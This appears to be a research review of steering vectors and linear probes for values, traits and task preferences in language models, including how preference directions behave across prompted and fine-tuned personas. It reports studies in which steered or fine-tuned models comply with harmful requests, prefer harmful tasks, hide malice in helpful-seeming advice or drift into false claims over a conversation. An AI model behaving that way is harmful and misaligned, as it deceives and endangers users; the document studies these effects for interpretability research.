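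The gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues tuned the steering on the same questionnaire. They chose the layer with the highest scores, and the greatest strength that lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points. Results on other models were weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at half that strength raised English scores by 1.22 with the intrinsic vector and 1.73 with the prompted vector. At full strength, the intrinsic gain rose to 1.54 but the prompted gain fell to 1.02, and the prompted vector lowered Chinese scores by 1.71. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering at half strength raised English scores by 0.80 and 0.65 but lowered most scores in the other languages, by about 1.6 points in Korean.

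A benchmark of text-based games, in which the model has to act, gives better evidence that the vectors affect values. Steering Qwen2.5-7B toward power increased power-seeking by 6.6% with the intrinsic vector and 11.3% with the prompted vector. Steering toward benevolence reduced power-seeking by about 3% with either vector. These opposite effects match the opposite positions of power and benevolence on the circle, and a general readiness to agree would not produce them.

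In this study, probes trained on the same activations classified the answers very accurately, but steering Qwen2.5-7B along them raised questionnaire scores by only 1.72 and 1.87, compared with 2.41 and 2.84 for the value vectors at the same strength. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern for truthfulness and sentiment.

### What a prompt adds to a value vector

The subtraction can exaggerate the difference between the two vectors, so the intrinsic vector may have more effect of its own on English ratings than it appears to in the last two rows of the table. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (1, 0) and the prompted vector is (1, 1), so prompting adds the second coordinate. Making each orthogonal to the other leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). If both coordinates raise questionnaire scores, the −0.5 in the intrinsic remainder reduces the gain from its first coordinate. A gain of 0.23 therefore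 doesn't show that the intrinsic vector contains almost nothing distinctive. In free-form answers, the two remainders had similar effects.

Part of what prompting adds is the same for every value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each of the ten values. The resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476, and their mean direction accounted for 48–68% of their variance. The researchers suggest that this common direction reflects compliance with instructions, and they tested it on tasks unrelated to values. Steering along it made the models follow instructions about gender in translations more often, but made little difference to strict JSON formatting, which seemed to be beyond the models' abilities.

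The prompted gains are harder to interpret because the vectors for the ten values partly share a direction. A researcher could measure the effect of this shared direction by steering along it alone and scoring all ten values. If all ten scores rose, part of each prompted gain would be unrelated to the value the vector was meant to move.

Other trait vectors may have the same problem. Anthropic's persona vectors also come from responses to prompts that tell a model to show a trait. Han and colleagues compared their vectors for power with the persona vector for altruism. Power and altruism should conflict, but the cosine was 0.23 for the prompted power vector, compared with 0.03 for the intrinsic one. A shared component for following the prompt would explain the higher cosine.

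### Do the vectors form a circle?

Han and colleagues next isolated the direction shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors for each value. In a principal component analysis of the ten shared directions, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance, whereas they would explain about 22% for ten unrelated directions. Related values were also close to one another.

They compared this layout with Schwartz's circle using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another. For the four broad groups of values, the fit had an R² of about 0.6–0.7. If this fit used only four points in a plane, it is weak evidence, because four random points fitted to a square reach 0.5 on average. The match for all ten values is more convincing because it was significantly better than the matches for random layouts. The directions that distinguish intrinsic from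 prompted vectors didn't form a circle.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested the circle with 20 finer values and 26,428 examples. Each example consists of a question, an answer that reflects a value, and an answer meant to be neutral toward it. Most come from arguments that people had labeled with the values behind them. With 20 equally spaced values, neighbors are 18° apart, so the theoretical similarity of two values k steps apart is

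similarity = cos(18° · k)

The theoretical similarity between two values is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs, and correlated the ranks of these cosines with the ranks of the theoretical similarities.

They compared seven steering methods. Four use differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. CAA uses the difference in means. SAS uses the difference in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more specific features. SphericalSteer rotates activations toward the difference in means, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The other three methods are based on training a vector to make the value-aligned answer more likely. OPT and BiPO carry out this training, while COLD-Steer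 estimates how one step of it would shift the activations.

The steering test had the model choose between a value-aligned answer and a neutral one, rather than answer a questionnaire. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often it chose the value-aligned answer.

| Method | Optimized for output? | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation with circle | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation with circle | Llama-3.1-8B: gain |
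|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | No | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | No | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | No | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | No | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Yes | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Yes | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Yes | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

BiPO and OPT steered Qwen about as well as most of the activation-based methods did, but their vectors had almost none of the circle's structure. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimizing for output can find any direction that changes the answer, even one the model doesn't normally use to represent the value. A direction can therefore move its target score without matching the factor behind it. The comparison is harder to interpret on Llama, because three of the activation-based methods also steered much more strongly than BiPO and OPT.

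A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but that calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values many times would give a fairer test.

Some of the circle could also come from the labels. Annotators often assigned several values to one argument, so related values may share examples, which would make their vectors similar. The researchers repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half the examples had a single label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. It also fell for unsteered activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the new sample may have been harder in general. The activation-based methods still matched the circle better than the others.

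### What happens to the other values?

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each of 20 values in turn and recorded the change in accuracy, the share of value-aligned answers, on questions about every other value. This gives each method a 20-by-20 transfer matrix, with steered values as rows and tested values as columns.

The raw entries reflect general effects as well as the relation between two values. Some vectors raise accuracy on almost every value, and accuracy on some values is easy to raise with any vector. The examples may contribute to these effects, because the value-aligned answers support a proposal while the neutral ones often object to its cost or side effects. A general direction for assent, like the one Lu and colleagues found, could therefore raise accuracy on all 20 values.

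To remove such effects, the researchers centered the matrix by subtracting the row and column means. For example, suppose steering toward benevolence raises scores by 8 points on average, the universalism score rises by 6 points on average across all vectors, and the mean of the whole matrix is 5. We would then expect steering toward benevolence to raise the universalism score by 8 + 6 − 5 = 9 points. If the score actually rises by 12, the centered entry is +3.

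They then multiplied each centered entry T(A, B) by the theoretical similarity of its two values and averaged over the 380 pairs of different values:

transfer score = (1/380) Σ T(A, B) · cos(18° · k(A, B))

An entry of +3 between neighbors adds 2.85 to the sum, and an entry of −3 between opposites adds 3, so the score is high when steering favors compatible values over conflicting ones.

Across the seven methods and two models, a better match to the circle went with a higher transfer score (rank correlation 0.84). The gain on the steered value predicted the transfer score almost as well (0.78), and 14 data points are too few to separate the two predictors. The researchers also tested whether centered effects declined with distance around the circle, using a rank correlation that ignores the size of the effects. The activation-based methods showed this decline more consistently, scoring 0.33–0.83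 on Qwen and 0.43–0.99 on Llama. The output-optimized methods scored 0.08–0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

These results show more orderly effects on other values, but the opposing values did not necessarily fall. If an opposing value gains 4 points when the expected gain is 10, its centered entry is −6 even though the model picks that value's answers more often than before. The raw matrix would show whether any opposing values fell. Individual entries are also imprecise. The researchers used 200 examples for each value and kept 10% for testing, so one changed answer out of about 20 moves an entry by 5 points.

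The models in the table are base models. Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, and its correlation with the circle was lower for every activation-based method. It fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. Since a base model has not been trained to have the Assistant's preferences, its circle probably reflects what it has learned about human values in general. A clear circle is therefore evidence that a model has learned how values relate to each other, but it isn't evidence that the model has those values itself.

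The trait directions of Hsu and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they came from personas rather than answers to questions about proposals. Instruction tuning may make a model's personas more organized while weakening the arrangement of values in ordinary text. Building both kinds of direction in the same pair of models would test this.

### Traits scored by a judge model

Most studies of trait vectors ask another language model, the judge, to rate how strongly each response shows the trait, instead of using questionnaires or choices. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* did this, and Zeng, Emami and Choi report in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) that *Persona vectors* checked its judge against human ratings. Even an accurate judge measures only how a response reads, so a higher rating doesn't show that the model would choose differently.

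Zeng and colleagues applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with scores from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts below 70 is steerable if it gains at least 10 points, and intractable if it gains less or the method can't produce a usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. The counts for gpt-oss-20b were 18, 29 and 5, excluding one trait for which the model produced no positive examples. Exaggerated styles such as hyperbole were among the traits that gained the most. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

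The natural traits may seem resistant to steering partly because their scores have little room to rise. A trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect on their questionnaire, where higher unsteered scores went with smaller gains (correlations of −0.66 and −0.74). Some of that correlation is automatic, since the gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score.

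The inventory's gains are harder to interpret because it has no comparison with random vectors and because gpt-oss-20b scored its own responses. Without the comparison, some traits might have changed under any disturbance of the same size.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B along two trait vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. If each vector moved a separate factor and the effects added up, both traits should have stayed about as strong as when steered alone. But in 107 pairs, at least one score fell by more than 20 points. Both vectors were at full strength, so their sum may have been too large for the model to process normally. Repeating the test at lower strength would show whether the traits interfere with each other.

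A judge can also give a high trait score to an answer that steering has made worse. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from talking like a pirate to being agreeable. As they increased the steering strength, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Personality traits scored an average of 90.8 under steering, slightly higher than the 87.9 from prompting the same model. But across all behaviors, relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting. A model could get a high score for a trait by talking about it instead of answering the question. They also found no meaningful relation between how well steering worked and how far apart the positive and negative examples were (r = −0.045).

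### Self-descriptions and decisions

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built directions from questionnaire scores and tested one of them with a forced choice. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. The questionnaire measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They then prompted the model with each character's explanations, recorded its activations on ordinary questions, and used regression to find a direction for each trait.

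The model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering along the extraversion direction moved its picks from one set to the other. A general readiness to agree can't explain this, because picking one statement meant leaving out another. The result also fits a change in an extraversion factor, which would move extraverted and introverted statements in opposite directions.

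Steering clearly moved one measure of extraversion, but there is little evidence that it moved the trait more broadly. At least half of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to build the direction. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect on the picks at any strength tested. Even without such a description, it barely changed open-ended answers.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, compared a judge's ratings with the model's decisions. They built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5-7B and used them to steer the model while it played economic games. In one game, the model received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3, so the vector changed the model's decisions as well as its words.

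The judge's ratings and the model's choices didn't always move together. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation, the altruism ratings tripled as the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 5, but the payments rose by only 50%. Forgiveness steering sometimes moved the two measures in opposite directions. When another player had betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering raised the forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. The steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

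Someone who looked only at the judge's ratings would have concluded that steering made the model more forgiving. Steering may have raised those ratings especially easily because Sun and Zhang had used the same judge to select the examples for the vectors. Steering along such a vector favors the kind of text the judge rates highly.

Negative steering with coefficients down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering increased its offers in two of the games. If altruism and selfishness were opposite ends of one factor, the offers should have kept falling. Sun and Zhang suggest that the two may lie along different directions, although responses became less coherent at high steering strengths.

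They also found a difference between the model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others. They built separate vectors from scenarios in which the model predicts another player's behavior. These changed its predictions more than the original altruism vector did, so the two kinds of vector seem to carry partly different information. To measure the model's own position on a trait, a researcher therefore needs examples in which the model itself decides, and should check the result against its decisions.

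## Does the direction stay the same when the persona changes?

The preference vector comes from the Assistant's choices, so it may not describe the choices of other characters. Gilg and colleagues analyzed 16 sets of utilities, one for the Assistant and 15 for personas, and found that two principal components explained 52% of the variance. This analysis is the closest their study comes to a factor estimate.

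Gilg and colleagues used the components to choose personas for their later experiments, but they didn't train a probe on the tasks' scores, so they didn't identify a direction in the activations for either component.

The 52% is also hard to interpret as evidence for a shared core. Gilg and colleagues plot each persona as a point, and an analysis of points usually begins by subtracting their average, which would remove every preference the personas share. If all 16 ranked the tasks identically, nothing would be left to analyze, even though their preferences would be fully shared. A better test for a core would rescale each persona's utilities separately and check whether all the loadings on the first component have the same sign. The loading for a persona called "evil" might have the opposite sign, because it was the only persona whose utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's.

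A factor found this way might also be specific to one model or one wording. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested 57 persona attributes on seven pairs of open models. A persona's effects could predict answers to new questions in the same model. But in OLMo-3, patterns fitted to the model itself predicted better than patterns from any of the other six pairs. After the prompts were reworded, refitting the pattern also worked better than rescaling the old one in all six pairs tested.

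### Seven personas with different tastes

If a probe transfers between two personas that like the same tasks, the result says little. Gilg and colleagues therefore grouped the personas by their utilities and took one from each group. They also added Aura, an AI character that believes it has subjective experience. They measured the final six personas and the Assistant again on 6,000 tasks. Examples from near the top and bottom of each ranking show how much the tastes differ:

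| Persona | Liked task | Disliked task |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Write a comic story set in the TV show *Outlander* | Bribe employees to leak information |
| Aura | Discuss whether stagnation can be good | List AI companies in a data table |
| Mathematician | Solve a problem about colliding steel balls | Write a scene for a romantic comedy |
| Strategist | Analyze a game with two boxes | Plan a healthy diet |
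| Contrarian | Say what a cube spinning at 8 billion RPM would do to a street | Give three tips for staying organized |
| Slacker | Say whether sharks are mammals | Exploit data breaches to hijack accounts |
| Evil | Create fictional documents and messages | Name three types of renewable energy |

The correlations between the personas' utilities ranged from −0.27, for the slacker and the evil persona, to 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist.

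### Can one persona's probe predict another's preferences?

Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe on each persona's utilities and activations. They applied each probe to activations recorded under every other persona, which gave 42 combinations. In every combination, the probe's readouts correlated with the active persona's utilities more strongly than the two personas' utilities correlated with each other. The readouts' correlation averaged about 0.44 and hardly changed between layers 25 and 53.

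A readout that stays the same across personas could also pass this comparison. If two personas each have a loading of 0.5 on a common factor and share nothing else, their utilities correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a readout of only the options' scores on that factor correlates with each persona's utilities at 0.5. A direction that fits the fixed-preference account could therefore exceed the comparison value for any two personas with positive loadings.

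The evil persona provides a better test. Its utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, but the readouts of the Assistant's probe correlated with them at +0.243. If the readouts had stayed the same as under the Assistant, where they correlated with the utilities at 0.867, and their errors were unrelated to the evil persona's utilities, the correlation would have been 0.867 × (−0.146), or about −0.13. For unchanged readouts to reach +0.243, the part of them unrelated to the Assistant's utilities would have to correlate at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that is also unrelated to the Assistant's, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

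So the readouts probably moved toward the evil persona's preferences, but not all the way, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. To measure the change directly, a researcher could take readouts on the same tasks with and without the evil prompt and compare how well each set predicts the evil persona's choices.

Transfer between two personas also depended on which one the probe was trained on. The two correlations for a pair typically differed by 0.19, and for the evil persona and the mathematician they differed by 0.45. Of all the probes, the slacker's was the best at predicting its own persona's choices and the worst at predicting other personas' choices, while the contrarian's was the reverse. One plausible reason is that a probe can predict the slacker's choices by detecting how short and easy a task is, which helps little with other personas. No such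 simple feature predicts what the contrarian likes, so its probe may rely more on a general evaluation.

### When harmful tasks score higher than benign ones

In a separate test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics. They gave the model a prewritten reply that fulfilled each request and read the Assistant probe at the end of the reply. On Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than their benign counterparts without a persona prompt, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe on the text encoder scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 without a persona prompt and 1.01 under the evil persona.

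Aura's prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and benign tasks, but benign tasks stayed ahead, so not every persona prompt produces the reversal. The current-evaluation account predicts this for a character that doesn't enjoy cruelty.

But the difference reversed cleanly only on Gemma, and only at the end of the model's own reply. At the end of the user's turn, where Gilg and colleagues had trained the probe, the evil prompt shrank the difference on both models without changing its sign. It had the same effect on Qwen-3.5-122B at the end of the reply.

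The position of the readout matters because preferences should be detectable before the model acts on them. By the end of the reply, the model has already processed a full answer to the harmful request, so the readout may reflect whether the answer suits the character. Cruel advice suits the evil persona but not the Assistant, so this would produce the same reversal without any preference between tasks.

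The results were different for other subjects. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a pathological liar, the gap between true and false statements went from about +1.9 standard deviations to −1.84 at the end of the user's turn. The changes on Qwen were smaller. For political opinions, Qwen's readouts reversed cleanly between Democratic and Republican personas, but on Gemma the Democratic prompt had a large effect and the Republican prompt had almost none. A reversal on one subject or model therefore doesn't reliably predict what the direction will do on another.

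### Steering under each persona

Gilg and colleagues next steered six personas along the Assistant's preference vector, again raising one task and lowering the other at layer 23. The average chance of choosing the raised task went from about 0.05 at a coefficient of −0.06 to about 0.95 at 0.06. The increase ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across personas. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, as it did for the Assistant.

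The evil persona's chance rose from 0.06 to 0.94. This is much closer to the current-evaluation account's prediction, which is a rise like the Assistant's, from 0.01 to 0.99. The fixed-preference account predicts a fall, which we can estimate roughly by using the correlation of −0.146 as the evil persona's loading. Under the Assistant, the same coefficients moved the log-odds from about −4.6 to 4.6. Multiplying these values by −0.146 gives 0.67 and −0.67, which corresponds to a fall in the chance from 0.66 to 0.34.

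Steering moved the evil persona's log-odds only about 60% as far as the Assistant's, and the average over all six personas was almost the same. Any persona prompt may make the model slightly less sensitive to steering. The shortfall could also arise if the direction partly encoded fixed option scores, but that explanation is less simple and fits the average less well, because personas with tastes closer to the Assistant's should then respond more strongly than the evil persona.

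When one task was harmful and the other benign, the evil persona tended to pick whichever task the researchers raised, even the benign one. This is evidence against another explanation, that the vector strengthens obedience to the persona prompt, because steering should then push the evil persona toward the harmful task whichever one they raised. The effect also survived when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, to which the model had replied "Understood." In that setup, the chance of choosing the raised task went from 0.10 to 0.90.

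Steering toward just one of two benign tasks barely changed the Assistant's choice, perhaps because the Assistant already liked both about as much as it could. Under the evil persona, the same steering raised the chance of choosing the task above 0.7. This fits the current-evaluation account, since the evil persona dislikes ordinary tasks and so has more room to like them better. By the same logic, steering toward harmful tasks should have had little effect on the evil persona. But when both tasks were harmful, all the personas responded about equally, so a limit on how much a persona can like a task can't be the whole explanation.

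Steering with the vector at every token made the active persona more pronounced. On open-ended questions with nothing to refuse, a coefficient of 0.03 raised a judge model's rating of the evil persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, so the vector doesn't encode evil as such. At the same coefficient, compliance with harmful requests reached 95% under the evil persona and 45% under the Assistant.

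Steering may have increased the evilness partly by making the model less likely to refuse the persona prompt. Without steering, the model declined to play the evil character when asked what makes a meaningful life, and described itself as a harmless AI assistant. The choice experiments mostly avoid this problem because they compare two tasks and count refusals separately.

### How much do the personas share?

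The probes for different personas pointed in mostly different directions, with an average cosine of only 0.09 between pairs. The highest was 0.31, for the mathematician and the strategist, and the slacker's probe was nearly at right angles to all the others. If the personas shared a single preference direction, we might expect their probes to point the same way.

A low cosine doesn't prove that two probes detect different things, since their readouts can still agree. A persona prompt also changes the activations, so the weights that best filter out noise for one persona may not be best for another. Still, a cosine of 0.09 is very low. Dropping a source of tasks changed the weights far less, leaving a cosine of at least 0.705.

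The readouts give better evidence of what the personas do not share. Gilg and colleagues found that, across the 30 combinations in which neither the training persona nor the active persona was the Assistant, the readouts had an average correlation of 0.674 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with the active persona's. If a probe trained on the mathematician is applied to the contrarian's activations, we would therefore expect its readouts to match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the contrarian's.

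Some of this resemblance could come from preferences the two personas share. After the researchers removed what the active persona's utilities could explain, the readouts still correlated with the training persona's utilities at 0.672, compared with 0.293 for the Assistant's utilities.

Gilg and colleagues argue that these figures rule out a probe that only detects how good a task is in general, because controlling for the active persona's utilities would also remove general goodness and leave a correlation near zero. But those utilities measure general goodness imperfectly. If every persona's utilities had a loading of 0.5 on general goodness and shared nothing else, a probe that detected only general goodness would still correlate at 0.45 with the training persona's utilities after controlling for the active persona's. It would correlate equally strongly with any other persona's utilities,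 including the Assistant's. The evidence that the probe carries something specific to its training persona is therefore the gap between 0.672 and 0.293.

This bias seems at odds with the steering results, which closely fit the current-evaluation account. Both results could hold if a probe responds to an evaluation and also to descriptive features that happen to predict what its training persona likes. For example, a probe trained on the mathematician might respond both to how good a task is for the active persona and to whether the task contains equations. The equation feature would bias the probe's readouts toward the mathematician's preferences, but it would have little effect on steering if the model doesn't use it when choosing. The steering experiments also used layer 23, while most of the transfer results come from layer 32, so the change of layer could explain part of the discrepancy.

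Training on a broader mix of personas should reduce this kind of bias, because a feature that predicts one persona's tastes will often fail for another. Gilg and colleagues tested this by training probes on one to four personas and predicting the utilities of personas left out of training. The average correlation rose from 0.49 with one persona to 0.71 with four. They kept the total at 2,000 training tasks, so the improvement must come from the variety of personas. The result also suggests that much of the failure to transfer came from the probe's training, and that the personas share more than the first results showed.

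In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a similar benefit for detecting deception and sycophancy. They had small Llama models answer questions as characters such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and averaged the activations for each character. They trained probes on only the three main components of variation among the characters. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activations, although some were worse at detecting the behavior in their own training dataset. Restricting a probe to differences between personas seems to remove some features that are specific to one dataset.

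### Is the Assistant underneath every persona?

On one popular view of language models, the same underlying agent plays every persona. If that agent had Assistant-like preferences, the readouts of probes trained on other personas should drift toward the Assistant's preferences. To look for this drift, Gilg and colleagues removed from the readouts everything that the training and active personas' utilities could explain, then correlated what was left with the utilities of each of the other personas.

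The mathematician's utilities matched the remainder best. The Assistant's came second but were about level with Aura's and the strategist's, so the remainder did not match the Assistant's especially well. Only the evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with the remainder.

This is evidence against a hidden Assistant, but the personas could still have a different kind of shared core. If most personas somewhat liked the same tasks, several of them would match the remainder about equally well, which is what happened. One could test this directly by estimating a common factor from all the personas' choices and checking whether its option scores explain the remainder.

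### Personas trained into the model

A prompted character might reuse the Assistant's preferences only because the prompt is in the model's context. Fine-tuning can build a character into the model's weights instead. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them responses from a sadistic character and half harmful medical and financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task over a benign one 78% of the time, and its topic preferences were roughly the reverse of the original model's.

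Probes trained on each model predicted that model's own utilities well, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. They barely transferred to the other model. On 1,207 shared tasks, the Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's utilities at +0.05.

The near-zero correlation with the sadist's utilities suggests that the old direction no longer carried much information about either the Assistant's preferences or the sadist's. If the sadist's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.5, for example, a readout that still reflected the Assistant's preferences would have correlated with the sadist's utilities at about −0.47. A readout that followed the sadist's evaluation should have shown a clearly positive correlation.

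Gilg and colleagues found the opposite in eleven characters fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, including poetic, sarcastic and sycophantic ones and one trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. They trained a probe on the original model and applied it to each character without a persona prompt. For all eleven, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the original model's utilities did. The malicious character's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions, almost the same figures as for the prompted evil persona. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of five layers separately for each character.

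The two tests differ in the size and type of model, the training data and the strength of the character, so we can't tell which difference matters. Testing the Assistant's probe on the same Qwen model, prompted to play a sadist, would be informative. If the probe failed there too, the cause would be Qwen or sadism rather than fine-tuning.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the harmful advice in the training data. The paper compares *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly, with other ways of inducing a persona. The experiments on Llama 3.3 70B measured how far false statements moved along a truth direction, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. After ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character's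 answers, claims that the character would have believed moved by only 0.05. After emergent misalignment, false claims about historical evils moved by 0.28. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction itself, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original.

But a rotation doesn't always prevent transfer. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the method used to train the Llama characters also rotated the truth direction, to an average cosine of 0.40. They used a larger Llama model, though, and preferences might behave differently from truth.

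A fine-tuned model may also keep the same kind of evaluation but represent it along a different direction. Researchers could check this by fitting a linear map between the two Qwen models' activations on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did for unrelated models, and applying it to the preference vector. If the mapped vector predicted the sadist's choices, the evaluation would have kept its role but changed direction.

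### Do other directions depend on the role?

Directions other than the preference vector also change with the persona. Researchers normally extract trait vectors, such as one for assertiveness, from the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also extracts them under prompted personas and finds that the vectors for the same trait differ in consistent ways. Larger differences between the vectors are associated with differences in how steering affects behavior and in how well probes work. This makes the differences less likely to be an accident of fitting, which is a concern with the low cosines between persona probes.

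These results also apply to the value vectors extracted with and without a prompt. The two kinds of vector for the same value may differ partly because the model is in a different role when it follows a prompt.

A role can also emerge during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, the same model in which steering controlled the choices of every persona. They supplied both possible answers to yes-or-no questions and trained a classifier on the activations at the answer to separate factual answers from false ones. They trained a similar classifier for ethical questions.

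In the simplest test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation gave two examples of reversed answers. Both directions soon reversed, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first classifier had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, since under normal conditions that is also the true answer. They trained a new classifier on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was meant to reverse its answers.

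The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model gradually came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. The direction's readouts reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

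In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The readouts for questions about consciousness switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to take a position itself. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma hardly showed these changes, so larger models may adapt more strongly to a role.

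A direction trained to withstand one change of context won't necessarily withstand another. A preference probe improved by training on four personas may still fail after a long conversation or on a character trained into the model, even if it predicts the preferences of a fifth prompted persona.

The effect of steering could reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to activations just before the answer, to predict whether the model would say yes. Steering along it made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but less likely after the one about chakras. The fixed-preference account would predict this kind of reversal for a persona with a negative loading. Gilg and colleagues didn't see one in their persona experiments, but they used prompts rather than long conversations.

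Sturgeon and colleagues found that the readouts changed much less with prompted personas. They used historical characters such as Darwin, and compared false claims the character would have believed with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether". Prompting raised the scores of the believed claims relative to the rejected ones, but the believed claims still scored close to the other false claims.

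One difference between the studies is where in the conversation they took readouts. Lampinen and colleagues took them from the model's own answers, and the evil persona's reversal on harmful tasks also appeared only at the end of the model's reply. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's message, but their results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's turn, so position isn't the full explanation. Playing Darwin may also require less of a change than adopting a persona's preferences, which have to influence which task the model picks, because a model can voice a Victorian's beliefs while still keeping track of modern science.

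### A map of roles

The persona utilities describe what each persona chooses, but researchers can also use activations to map the personas themselves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, subtracted the average over all roles and ran a principal component analysis. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the roles.

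In each model, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as a bard to professional ones such as an evaluator. The Assistant was only 3% of the roles' range away from the professional end, while on the other main components it was nearer the middle. The first component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between models.

A preference factor doesn't have to match this direction. Each row in the map of roles is a character, so a component describes how the model's activations differ between characters. A preference direction instead has to distinguish between options for the same character. A persona prompt could move every task's activations far along the Assistant Axis without changing which task the persona prefers.

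The map also shows that distance from the Assistant doesn't determine a character's preferences. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. But when Lu, Gallagher and colleagues assigned Qwen3-32B a role and then made a harmful request, its answers tended to be more harmful the farther its activations were from the Assistant along the axis (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

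Researchers could fit utilities to each role's choices, estimate the role's loading on a common preference factor, and test whether its position on the map predicts that loading. They would need several components, because a component that separates the Assistant from both the angel and the demon can't also capture how the angel and the demon differ.

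## What would agreement or mismatch show about a stable preference core?

A stable preference core is a pattern in a model's choices, while a direction describes how the model produces them, so a direction's behavior across personas does not show whether a core exists. If the contrarian uses the same option scores as the Assistant but picks whatever scores lowest, the readout stays fixed across the two personas even though they share no preferences. Conversely, each persona could evaluate every task afresh, so that the readout reflects that persona's own evaluations, and all of them could still rate fraud low. Evidence for a core therefore has to come from the loadings, and a direction can then help explain how the model represents it.

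| Result | What it supports | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicts and steers, readout fixed across personas | Option scores that all personas use, perhaps in different ways | The direction detects topic or wording, which a persona prompt doesn't change |
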